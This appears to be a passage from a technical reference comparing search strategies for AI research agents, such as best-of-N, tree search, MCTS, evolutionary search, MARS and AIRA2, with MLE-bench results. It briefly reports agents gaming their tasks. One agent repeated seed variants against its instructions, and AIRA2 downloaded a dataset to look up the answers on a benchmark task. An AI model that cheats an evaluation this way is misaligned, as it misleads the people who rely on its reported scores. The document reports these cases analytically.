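The mathematics of best-of-N helps explain this. If scores are normally distributed, tripling the number of ideas from 80 to 240 raises the expected best score by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Evolutionary search can raise the whole distribution by building on ideas that already work. On the mathematics task, Sonnet found that a simpler training objective did better than GRPO's standard one. It used that objective in all later batches and reached 69.4%, mostly by tuning the settings precisely. In best-of-N, Sonnet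 would have had to rediscover the objective independently for each idea.

The comparison covers one model, one task and three batches, so we can't infer from it how large the advantage would be elsewhere. GPT-5's and Sonnet's searches stopped improving early. Of the three models tested, only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Comparing the methods at an equal number of ideas also leaves out elapsed time. Each nanoGPT experiment uses eight GPUs, so a lab with 1,920 GPUs could test all 240 independent best-of-N ideas in one 25-minute round. Evolutionary search needs three rounds but only 640 GPUs. A lab with plenty of GPUs and a tight deadline might still choose best-of-N.

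In the same experiments, the kind of idea with the worse average produced the best result, which made it more valuable for a wide search. Over GPT-5's whole search on nanoGPT, its ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.894, far worse than the starting script's 3.255, but the best reached 3.170. Its ideas for changing existing settings were much safer, with an average loss of 3.254, but the best reached only 3.195.

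### Duplicate ideas

Agents with the same model and instructions tend to start with similar ideas, so 16 runs count for less than 16 independent draws. Suppose the 16 runs pursue only four different ideas, and a run's score depends entirely on its idea. The best of the 16 is then only as good as the best of four, which is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.77. Each run is still a sixteenth of the full length, so the spread needed to beat a single full-length run rises from 2.3*g* to 3.9*g*. In practice, two agents will carry out the same idea differently, so the threshold should lie between these two values.

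An early measurement suggested that duplication could be severe. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and two co-authors had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas were unique, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the model continued. The exact figure depends on the threshold, and similarly worded ideas can differ in a detail that matters for an experiment, but the later batches still added very little.

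Using different models may not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues found that the first AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas across separate runs and even across different models. Two of the four papers they highlighted on one topic proposed versions of the same design, a network with two specialized branches. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas cover a substantially narrower range than those of human researchers. Judging ideas one at a time won't reveal this, because each idea can look novel and sensible even when the whole collection is narrow.

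Training a model to produce better ideas can make duplication worse. In another experiment by Si and colleagues, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, was trained with a reward based on how well each of its ideas performed. At the start, 51 of its 128 nanoGPT ideas made one of two simple changes, either switching to a different way of normalizing the network's signals or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of the 128 did. The model had learned to propose safe ideas. Their average score rose, but the best score in each batch didn't, and best-of-N keeps only the best idea.

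An agent can also use up its attempts on repeats of a single method. A comment on the forum post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an agent that had to make 20 submissions on an image task. Its last 13 submissions used the same algorithm with different random seeds, although its instructions warned it against tuning to the validation score.

One remedy is to give the model new material. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan literature searches to broaden its current set of ideas, then generate more ideas from the papers it found. After several rounds, this produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same system without the planning. Agents that share results during a run can also avoid repeating one another, but their runs are then no longer independent.

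Another remedy keeps the agents apart and uses chance to spread them out. The research group Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. As Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports, their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. Under such a split, any two agents would have about a 1 in 60 chance of picking the same one. When the agents used a weighted random draw instead, the equivalent figure was about 890 projects. (It can exceed the number of agents because it describes how likely they are to overlap.)

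To make the draw, an agent divides the field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and picks one with a real random number generator. It then divides the chosen option and draws again until it reaches a single project. The random step is essential, because agents that listed their options and then took their favorite weren't clearly more spread out than agents that had no help.

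Averroes Labs designed the draw for agents choosing a project in a broad field, and recommends against using it when the task already specifies a question. A designer of parallel runs could still use it to give each run a different starting approach, such as a convolutional network, a transformer or a new way of preparing the data. Some runs would then start from an approach the model considers second-best, which would probably lower the average score. The best of four runs is about one standard deviation above the mean, so the draw would improve the best score if it raised the standard deviation of true scores by at least as much as it lowered the mean. Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much quality its agents gave up by following the draw, so it's unclear whether the best score would improve in practice.

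## Tree search and evolutionary search

Independent runs can't use one another's results, and greedy hill-climbing throws away any idea that starts badly. Tree search avoids both problems by keeping every candidate and recording which earlier candidate each one came from. The agent can start with several ideas, run a few experiments on each, and use the rest of its budget on whichever looks best. The simplest search policies always extend the best candidate so far, while more complex ones also extend some of the others.

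### Extending the best candidate

AIDE's search policy is a fixed rule in ordinary code, so the language model doesn't decide where to work next. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the rule is roughly this:

```
if there are fewer drafts than planned:
    write a new script from nothing
otherwise, if a script crashed and has repair attempts left:
    try to repair it
otherwise:
    improve the script with the best validation score
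```

In the image classifier example, AIDE might draft a convolutional network with 12% error, a transformer with 14%, and a third script that crashes. It then repairs the crashed script, which gets 13% error.

From then on, AIDE behaves much like greedy hill-climbing that starts from the convolutional network. The transformer stays in the tree, but AIDE doesn't return to it while another script has a lower error. AIDE's main advantages over autoresearch are its choice of starting points and its more persistent repairs. If five of 100 experiments are drafts, AIDE uses the other 95 to repair scripts or improve whichever one has the lowest error at the time.

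Even this simple policy was useful with early models. Jiang and colleagues tested AIDE on 16 Kaggle competitions on tabular data, using GPT-4 Turbo. On average it beat 51% of the human entrants. AutoGPT, an agent that makes a plan and carries it out, beat 32% with the same model. The two agents differ in much more than how they search, so tree search may not explain the gap.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) adapts AIDE's approach to whole research projects. A separate manager program runs the tree search in several stages, and later experiments start from the best scripts found so far. This suits research whose goal changes, for example from getting a method to work to testing why it works. However, a promising but unfinished script may be dropped when a stage ends.

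### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) became known as a method for playing board games. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, describe it as a cycle of four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root of the tree and move down, choosing one branch at each fork.
2. **Expansion.** Add a new position at the end of that path.
3. **Simulation.** Play the game out from there, often with random moves, and record the result as a reward.
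4. **Backpropagation.** Update the average reward and the number of visits for every position on the path.

For the selection step, many programs use a formula called UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bound for Trees. At each fork, the program chooses the child with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*).

*Q* is the average reward over all visits to the child, *n* is the number of visits to the child, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is a constant that the designer picks. The first term favors branches that have done well. The second term falls as *n* grows and rises slowly as the search visits the other children, so it favors branches that the search has rarely tried.

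Suppose a parent has had 10 visits, and rewards run from 0 to 1. It has three children:

| Child | Average reward *Q* | Visits *n* | √(ln 10 / *n*) | Total with *c* = 0.1 | Total with *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 6 | 0.62 | **0.76** | 1.01 |
| B | 0.62 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| C | 0.55 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.70 | **1.31** |

With *c* = 0.1 the search chooses A, which has the best average. With *c* = 0.5 it chooses C, which has the worst average but has been visited only once. The switch happens at about *c* = 0.17.

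The constant matters even more over several steps. Suppose every new reward equals the average of its branch. With *c* = 0.5, the next two visits go to C and the third to B before the search returns to A. With *c* = 0.1, the next 22 visits all go to A. Either setting is fine when a visit takes a millisecond, because the search will soon have visited every branch many times. But if each visit is an hour of training, the search would spend 22 hours on A with *c* = 0.1, based on ten results.

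### When each visit is a training run

A research agent has no quick way to simulate what a script might lead to, so it has to run each new candidate and use the score of that one run as the reward. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports run times for a tree search built at Google. Running one candidate took an average of 1.2 minutes for a COVID forecasting task and 192 minutes for predicting zebrafish brain activity. Running a hundred of the zebrafish experiments one after another would take about 13 days.

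With so few visits, a search has little data beyond the first levels of the tree. Suppose each candidate can have five children and the search spreads 100 experiments evenly. Each of the five main branches gets 20 visits, and each of the 25 branches one level down gets about four. The next level has 125 possible candidates, and the search can try just over half of them.

Four visits per branch are too few to compare branches reliably by their average scores. Suppose one branch's true mean is higher than another's by half the standard deviation of scores within a branch. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the worse branch will have the higher average about 24% of the time after four visits each, compared with about 6% after 20 visits each. UCT's bonus for rarely tried branches is meant to correct such mistakes, but correcting them takes more visits.

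The average score of a branch may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a research agent only has to submit one script. A branch with scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90 has a lower average than a branch with three scores of 0.72, but it contains the best candidate. Averaging makes sense in a game because the result of each simulation is a noisy estimate of how good a move is.

A script can also be edited in unlimited ways, whereas a board position has a fixed list of legal moves. Standard UCT tries every child once before revisiting any, because a child with *n* = 0 gets an infinite bonus. With unlimited possible children, the search would never get past the first level. Designers must either cap the number of children or use a different selection rule.

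Aygün and colleagues chose a different rule. Their search doesn't move down from the root at all. It compares every candidate in the tree directly and extends the one with the highest value of

rank + *c* · (1/*T*) · √*V*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *V*).

Here *T* is the number of candidates in the tree. *V* is one plus the candidate's number of descendants, and *V*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the sum of *V* over the whole tree. Using ranks instead of raw scores lets the same constant *c* work whether a task measures accuracy or dollars. The researchers set *c* to 1.

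Suppose a tree has 100 candidates, ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with an average of five ancestors each, so *V*ₜₒₜₐₗ is 600. A new candidate gets a bonus of 0.12, while a leader with 23 descendants gets 0.01. The search will therefore choose a new candidate over the leader if the new one ranks within about eleven places of the top. Unlike AIDE, it regularly expands the runners-up, but it still ignores most of the tree.

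Progress in these searches came in sudden jumps. One task was to combine measurements of individual cells from different laboratories while removing differences the laboratories had introduced. In a 500-candidate search on this task, the most valuable idea appeared at attempt 429, and the final script scored 14% higher than the best published method. Across these searches, scores leveled off only after 300 to 1,000 candidates, more than many research agents can run.

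### Google's comparison with independent calls

Aygün and colleagues developed their system on 16 "playground" competitions from Kaggle's 2023 season, which are simple practice contests using tabular data on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured each method by its average percentile on the public leaderboard. Tree search did substantially better than both a single call to the model and the best of 1,000 calls.

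Only the comparison with 1,000 calls is informative about search. Any method that makes hundreds of attempts should beat a single attempt, as best-of-N sampling shows. Giving the rival method 1,000 attempts largely ruled out the explanation that tree search won because it had more attempts.

But tree search differs from independent calls in two ways. The model sees an earlier script and its score, and the search policy chooses which script. Greedy hill-climbing would also show the model an earlier script, so without a comparison to a single line of 1,000 improvements, we can't tell how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from the tree. The test also somewhat favors tree search, because the researchers had chosen the design and the value of *c* to do well on these same 16 competitions.

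Nature published the work in May 2026, according to Dorfman and Brenner's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (2026). Google also uses that name for the system. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains some of the same objections. One referee called the single call and the best of 1,000 "weak baselines" and said a comparison with AIDE was outdated. Another pointed out that the results chart didn't make clear whether the differences were statistically significant.

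A revised version of the paper adds a test with five models on the cell-data task, where higher scores are better, and on flu forecasting, where lower scores are better. Each figure is the best validation score from three repetitions.

| Model | Cell data: best-of-N | Cell data: tree search | Flu: best-of-N | Flu: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
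| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Scores typically vary between repetitions by about 0.01 on the cell data and about 1 on flu. Tree search won by more than this in seven of the ten comparisons. The other three, including the only one that best-of-N won, are too close to show which method is better. The paper reports 1,000 attempts for best-of-N and 128 candidates for tree search. If both figures are right, tree search won most of these comparisons with about an eighth as many experiments.

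GPT-5's first attempts at the cell-data task were already so good that the choice of method hardly mattered. Aygün and colleagues expect this to happen on more tasks as models improve, leaving tree search useful mainly for the hardest ones. Their table is less clear, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, gained more from tree search on the flu task than any other model.

### Evolutionary search

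Every candidate in a tree has one parent, but evolutionary search can also make a candidate from two or more. The method comes from genetic programming, which is much older than language models. A genetic programming system keeps a population of programs, scores them, selects some of the better ones as parents, and produces new programs by mutation, which changes one parent, and crossover, which combines pieces of two.

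According to Aygün and colleagues, language models improved on older systems because they can read two parent programs and write a script that uses the data preparation from one and the network from the other. Older systems mostly mutated programs at random and swapped fragments of code between them, and a random change to a working program usually breaks it.

The researchers tested such combinations on the cell-data task. They paired 11 methods that their search had already implemented in all 55 possible ways. For each pair, a model described how the two scripts differed, and a new tree search received this description with an instruction to combine the best parts of both. Of the 55 hybrids, 24 beat both parents, 22 beat only one, and 9 beat neither.

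If a hybrid's score were another random draw from the same distribution as its parents' scores, it would beat both parents a third of the time, or in about 18 of the 55 cases. Merging therefore did better than chance, but perhaps by less than it appears from the raw count. Each hybrid also benefited from three searches, its own and one for each parent. A fair test would give each parent the same extra search budget without merging.

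The best script in the cell-data experiments combined two methods, although the researchers had asked for only one. It applied a known correction to the whole dataset, then used the requested method, which matches similar cells across laboratories. When the researchers added the same correction to the published version of the matching method, its score rose too.

The main danger in evolutionary search is that a leading candidate's descendants take over the population. If their number doubles every generation, they can fill a population of 16 in four generations. After that, crossover mostly combines scripts that are already alike. A common remedy is to split the population into *islands*, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members.

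Suppose an agent can run 100 experiments across four islands. Each island runs ten experiments and then sends a copy of its best script to the next island. An island whose scripts have converged on convolutional networks might receive a transformer, which the agent can then borrow parts from or develop further. Islands that never exchange scripts are four independent parallel runs, while islands that exchange them after every experiment are effectively one population. The designer has to choose an interval long enough for a new idea to improve before it competes with the current best script.

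AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary coding agent, is a well-known system of this general kind. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) notes that it needs a clear metric for checking solutions, which a human expert must define in advance. AIDE and the tree searches above have the same requirement. A more elaborate search policy can't make up for a score that measures the wrong thing, and may find the score's flaws faster.

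### Sharing results between branches

Much of what an agent learns in one branch is useful in the others. *ML-Master* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines MCTS with a memory that shares this information between branches. When the model plans a new candidate, it receives the results and main insights from the parent and from candidates at the same depth in other branches. In the twelve-experiment tree from the start of this reference, the model planning experiment 10 would see the parent (candidate 3) and candidates 4 to 7, but not 8 or 9. The model can use the parent's results to continue that line of work and the other results to avoid repeating what has already been tried.

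ML-Master runs three branches at once. When one finishes, its worker returns to the root and picks the branch with the highest UCT value among those no other worker is exploring. The search stops expanding a candidate after more than three attempts have failed to beat its best ancestor by at least 0.001.

Its rewards are much coarser than validation scores. A candidate that crashes gets −1. Any other candidate gets one point each for setting a new record, fixing its parent's bug, and completing a round of improvement. A script that narrowly misses the record therefore gets the same zero for quality as one that is far worse, and a successful bug fix gets as many points as a new record. The branch averages measure how often work on a branch has succeeded, which may be quite different from how good its scripts are.

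On MLE-bench's 75 competitions, ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of attempts, using DeepSeek-R1 and 12 hours per competition. Liu and colleagues ran AIDE with the same model, and it won medals in 14.7%. They ran AIDE only once per competition, but a gap of 11 medals in 75 is probably too large to be luck. The cause is harder to identify because ML-Master has a different search policy, a different memory and three parallel workers, and the researchers didn't test these separately.

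### MARS

MARS, from Google Cloud, adds the cost of experiments to MCTS. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't prefer a script that is 0.1% more accurate but takes ten hours to train instead of one. Their search first rescales each validation score to a number *G* between 0, for the worst candidate so far, and 1, for the best. The reward is then

*R* = *G* · (*t* / *L*)^(−0.07),

where *t* is the candidate's running time and *L* is the time limit. Because the exponent is small, so is the adjustment. Halving the running time raises the reward by 5%, and cutting it from four hours to one raises it by 10%. A one-hour script with *G* = 0.82 gets about the same reward as a four-hour script with *G* = 0.90.

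The rescaling can make speed more important than intended. Suppose three scripts have accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and a fourth, badly broken one has 0.10. The good scripts then have *G* values of 0.97, 0.99 and 1, and the gap between the best and worst of them is smaller than the bonus for running twice as fast.

MARS allows each working script at most two children, so the search has to go deeper or move to another branch. If the best score hasn't improved after a set number of working scripts, the search returns to the root and drafts a new script. This gives MARS a way to escape plateaus, which AIDE does not have.

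The agent also writes down lessons after each successful run. One model call summarizes the logs, and another compares the script with the best one so far and tries to work out which change caused the difference in score. In a competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, a combination of two networks scored 0.976, while one of them alone scored 0.982. The agent concluded that the weaker network had trained too slowly and was making the combined predictions worse. It recorded the lesson that it should avoid simple averages of networks that differ so much in quality.

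Whenever the model plans an improvement, it receives the 30 most recent lessons and must cite any that it uses. About 66% of solutions used at least one lesson, and 63% of the lessons used came from a different branch. This shows that the model uses lessons from other branches, but not that doing so helps. In a tree with five equal branches, 80% of all lessons would come from other branches anyway. Some lessons are also wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked all 3,611 lessons from one set of runs and judged that 88% gave the right cause, so a typical set of 30 would include three or four mistaken lessons.

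Chen and colleagues compared MARS with AIDE and with AIRA-dojo, Toledo and colleagues' agent, in the same environment. Every agent used the same underlying model and had one A100 GPU and 24 hours for each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. They repeated everything three times. They also ran a version of MARS with only four hours.

| Agent | Medal rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medal rate, Gemini 3 Pro | Model fees per competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
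|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | $10.60 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | $39.00 |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | $60.50 |
| MARS, 4 hours | 28.4% | not reported | $9.60 |

MARS won far more medals than AIDE with both models, given the same hardware and time. Its model fees were also nearly six times as high, mostly because its prompts include so many lessons and so much code. The four-hour version of MARS had slightly lower fees than AIDE and still did better in a sixth of the time. But at roughly equal fees, MARS's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to about five.

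The comparison controls for the model and the hardware, but it tests whole agents, which differ in more than their search. Besides its search and its lessons, MARS looks up suitable models on the web before it starts, and it splits its programs into several files instead of writing a single script. On MLE-bench Lite, its best solutions averaged about 1,100 lines in seven files. When it had to write single scripts, the average fell to 475 lines and it won fewer medals.

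Another experiment changed only the search policy, using the 22 Lite competitions. Cost-aware MCTS did better than both plain MCTS and a greedy rule that always extended the best candidate. Under cost-aware MCTS, 19.5% of candidates set a new record, compared with 16.1% under plain MCTS, but this difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Removing the lessons caused a drastic drop in performance, which suggests that much of MARS's lead over AIDE comes from the lessons, and not only from how the search chooses a branch.

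## What search policies add on MLE-bench

MARS and AIDE differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their medal rates how much a better search policy helps. To find out, Toledo and colleagues treated AIDE as a search policy plus a set of operators, replaced each part separately, and tested the resulting agents on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite.

### Changing policies and operators separately

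The researchers replaced AIDE's greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and with an evolutionary search.

They also wrote a second set of operators, called AIRA, which use the more selective memory described earlier. With these operators, the agent is instructed to make a minimal change the first few times it works on a candidate and more ambitious changes later. The model is also instructed to reason explicitly before it answers, which made its output about twice as long.

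Every agent had one H200 GPU and 24 hours per competition. The researchers ran each agent 20 times per competition with the model DeepSeek-R1, so each medal rate below is an average over 440 runs.

| Operators | Search policy | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Greedy | 39.8% |
| AIDE | MCTS, three exploration settings | almost the same |
| AIDE | Evolutionary | no gain |
| AIRA | Greedy | 45.5% |
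| AIRA | MCTS | 47% |
| AIRA | Evolutionary | above 39.8% |

With AIDE's operators, the choice of policy hardly mattered. MCTS had similar medal rates whether the exploration constant was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. With the AIRA operators, all three policies beat the original AIDE.

Toledo and colleagues summarize the overall rise as 39.6% to 47.7%, which differs slightly from their detailed results. In those results, the new operators account for 5.7 percentage points of the rise and MCTS for about 1.5.

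A medal rate from 440 runs has a standard error of at most 2.4 points, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of at most 3.4 points. The gain from MCTS could easily be chance, while the gain from the operators is probably real. The gold medal results are also inconclusive, because greedy search won slightly more with DeepSeek-R1 and MCTS won slightly more with OpenAI's o3. Zou and colleagues later found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search on a different set of research tasks.

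The largest gain came without changing AIDE's operators or search policy. When the researchers ran AIDE with o1-preview in their new software environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with the 35.2% that Chan and colleagues had reported. Some of this gain may be due to hardware, because the researchers used an H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory, while the benchmark's default is an A10 with 24 GB.

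### Why weak operators limit every policy

Whichever candidate the search policy chooses, an operator still has to improve it.

Suppose the image classifier agent has a convolutional network with 8.9% error and a transformer with 14%. A greedy policy ignores the transformer, while MCTS sometimes returns to it. If one improvement attempt in five succeeds and each success lowers the error by 0.5 points, the transformer needs eleven successes to overtake the convolutional network, or about 55 experiments. An agent with a budget of 50 would probably do better to ignore it. If each success lowers the error by 2 points, the transformer needs only three successes, or about 15 experiments, so the same MCTS policy has enough budget to explore it.

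Operators also determine how much the branches differ. If every draft is a convolutional network with slightly different settings, an agent that spreads its experiments across the branches will get much the same results as one that concentrates on a single branch.

Experiments with newer models also suggest that operators matter more than policies. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways of building an agent on 29 MLE-bench competitions. The largest effect came from letting the model read files and run code while it worked on a candidate, instead of making it write a whole script in one reply.

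Another possible explanation for the results with AIDE's operators is that the validation scores were too noisy to show which branch was better, so even a good policy would often have chosen the wrong one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier experiment, and that experiment's own data show that the scores were a problem.

### The gap between validation and test scores

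Toledo and colleagues compared the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores with its actual medal rate. Over 24 hours, the implied rate kept rising, while the actual rate leveled off and fell slightly.

To measure how much agents lose by picking their final candidate by validation score, one experiment still used validation scores to guide the search but picked the final candidate by its test score. This raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 points (the paper's summary gives 9 to 13).

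In another version, test scores guided the search as well as the final choice. Medal rates then rose by 9.4 points for MCTS, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 for greedy search, all with AIRA operators. Picking the right final candidate was enough to get the whole gain for MCTS and evolutionary search, but not for greedy search, so inaccurate scores must also have misdirected the greedy search itself. This makes sense because a greedy agent builds everything on the current leader. If the leader's score was too high by chance, the agent can waste much of the run, whereas the other policies still do some work on other candidates.

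If we add these gains to the ordinary medal rates, then with perfect scores greedy search would win medals in about 60% of attempts and MCTS in about 56%. MCTS may therefore have helped mainly by protecting against unreliable scores.

The gains also exaggerate what a better way of choosing candidates could achieve. Test scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest of many favors candidates that happened to do well on the test data, and that luck then counts toward the medal.

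### Why the best of many scores is too good

We can see where the gap comes from by extending the earlier calculation for image classifiers to candidates that differ in quality. Suppose their average true error is 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the noise in each measurement again has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If quality and noise are independent, the measured errors have a standard deviation of

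√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points.

If they also follow normal distributions, the lowest of 100 measured errors will be about 2.51 standard deviations, or 1.25 points, below the mean. True quality accounts for 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the variance in the measurements, so on average 36% of the winner's lead over the mean comes from quality and 64% from luck.

| Candidates compared | Winner's measured error | Winner's true error | Inflation | True error of the best candidate |
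|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0 | 10.00% |
| 10 | 9.23% | 9.72% | 0.49 points | 9.54% |
| 100 | 8.75% | 9.55% | 0.80 points | 9.25% |
| 1,000 | 8.38% | 9.42% | 1.04 points | 9.03% |

The inflation grows because each extra candidate is another chance for a very lucky measurement. About 2.3% of measurements beat the true value by more than two standard deviations of the noise. The chance that at least one does is 21% with 10 candidates and 90% with 100. Going from 10 candidates to 100 lowers the winner's measured error by 0.48 points but its true error by only 0.17.

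This affects wide and long searches alike. Eight parallel agents that make 12 candidates each and one agent that makes 96 in a row both finish by picking the best of 96 scores. A long search has a further problem, because later candidates build on earlier ones that scored well by luck. In a wide search, each agent may hold out different images for validation, and an agent with easy images will appear to have the best candidate.

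Brilliantov and colleagues measured this gap for several strategies. With best-of-N, the submitted candidate ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best one the agent had produced, the largest gap of the four search strategies they tried. The gap was only 1.9 points for an agent working in one long session, possibly because it used the same validation code throughout. In another test, on 14 competitions, running three such sessions in parallel raised the best candidate from the 69.3rd percentile to the 71.8th, but raised the submitted one only from the 66.5th to the 67.8th.

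In the calculation above, comparing more candidates never makes the winner worse on average. Real runs do sometimes get worse with more candidates, and faulty evaluations are one likely reason. Suppose a bug gives one candidate in 200 a perfect score. The chance of at least one such candidate is 5% among 10 candidates, 39% among 100 and 99% among 1,000. If one appears, the agent will submit it, and a greedy agent will also spend the rest of the run trying to improve it.

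When Toledo and colleagues extended their runs to 90 hours, the MCTS agent began to get worse after about 50 hours. The greedy agent with AIRA operators peaked at a medal rate of about 53% before it declined too.

### What AIRA2 changed

Hambardzumyan, Toledo and many of the same researchers then built AIRA2. They thought agents were held back by running one experiment at a time, by unreliable self-reported scores, and by fixed operators that couldn't react to what happened when the code ran.

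AIRA2 has eight workers, each with its own GPU. A central program keeps a population of candidates and gives each worker a new job as soon as that worker finishes its last one, so no worker has to wait for another's slower experiment. To choose a parent, the program ranks the *N* candidates and picks the one at rank *r* with probability proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)⁵. In a population of ten, it picks the best candidate 45% of the time and one of the bottom five only 2% of the time. In 15% of jobs, a worker merges two candidates.

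To make the scores reliable, the program uses the three-way data split and hidden answers described earlier, with the same split for every candidate. It also replaces the fixed operators with workers that are themselves agents and can inspect the data, run small tests and fix errors before handing in a candidate.

The researchers tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions of mixed difficulty, with three runs on each. They also removed its parts one at a time. The figures are average percentile ranks against the human entrants, and every version except the first used Gemini 3 Pro.

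| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Operators that write a script in one reply | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents score their own candidates | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Best-of-N instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

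Reliable scoring made the largest difference for AIRA2, an agent with eight GPUs. Without it, AIRA2 scored 15 points lower after 24 hours and made no further progress in the next two days. Replacing evolution with best-of-N, in which workers start from scratch each time, lowered its score by about 8 points after 24 hours and 11 after 72.

After 24 hours, simpler operators score only 3 points lower, a smaller gap than we might expect from the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that evolution partly compensates for the simpler operators. A worker that can't run code still receives the parent's error messages and output, so it can fix over several jobs what an interactive worker would fix in one.

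The reported standard errors are 3 to 4 points, but they seem to include differences in difficulty between competitions. Those differences affect all versions equally, so comparisons between versions probably have smaller errors. Three runs per competition is still few, and Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten because the ranking of agents can change with fewer.

AIRA2 also helps explain why earlier agents got worse on long runs. Choosing its final candidate on data separate from that used for search scores made little difference, and test performance kept improving. If its workers had been overfitting to the search data, the separate data should have given clearly better results. The researchers concluded that inconsistent scoring had caused the earlier declines. Comparing many candidates still inflates scores, however, and after 24 hours AIRA2's submissions ranked about 4 percentile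 points below the best candidates it had produced.

Hidden answers don't prevent every kind of cheating either. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. When the researchers read the code, they found problems with five of those 11 results. In one task, which involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and looked up the answers.

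An MLE-bench competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms shows how the parts of AIRA2 can work together. One worker gave its network an extra quantity to predict during training, and the validation score got worse. AIRA2 still chose this candidate as a parent, where a greedy policy would have gone back to the earlier version. The next worker saw from the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving. It trained a larger network for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. Merging this candidate with the data preparation from a much weaker one raised the score to silver, and further work raised it to gold.

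### Parallel hardware at equal GPU-hours

After 24 hours, AIRA2 ranked 15 points higher with eight GPUs than with one, but the eight-GPU version had used eight times as many GPU-hours. When both versions had used 24 GPU-hours, the eight-GPU version led by 3.1 points. Its lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144.

The lead must come mostly from a different pattern of search, since one GPU could run the same experiments in the same order, only more slowly. Eight workers start before there are any results to build on, so they produce eight separate first candidates. Later, several of them may extend the same parent at once. A single-GPU agent could imitate this by writing eight drafts before improving any of them. Comparing against such an agent would better show what the hardware itself adds.

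More GPUs are much less useful if the workers can't build on each other's candidates. After 72 hours, best-of-N on eight GPUs had reached a percentile rank of 65.2, while evolution on just one GPU had reached 63.5. With eight GPUs each, evolution's advantage over best-of-N also grew with the budget, from 5.2 points at 24 GPU-hours to 7.8 at 192 and 10.8 at 576.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to estimate how many workers a given budget should pay for. With *N* workers running for *t* hours, the predicted percentile rank is

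*P* = 100 · *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 · log₁₀(2.631*t* + 1) · log₁₀(4.854*N* + 1).

For a fixed budget of *C* = *N* · *t* GPU-hours, *g* is highest when 2.631*t* = 4.854*N*, so *N* = √(0.542*C*). The best split should therefore be about four workers for six hours each with 24 GPU-hours, and about ten workers for 19 hours each with 192 GPU-hours.

The formula fits the Gemini 3 Pro results closely, but the best split of compute it predicts depends heavily on the model. With the constants fitted for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best split of 192 GPU-hours is about four workers for 48 hours. That version also seems to underestimate short parallel runs. It predicts a rank of about 62 for eight workers after three hours, but the measured rank was 71.7. Neither version applies to independent runs, because AIRA2's workers draw on a shared population.

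### Where results stand in late 2026

When Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench in 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of competitions. The best published medal rates on all 75 competitions are now above 70%.

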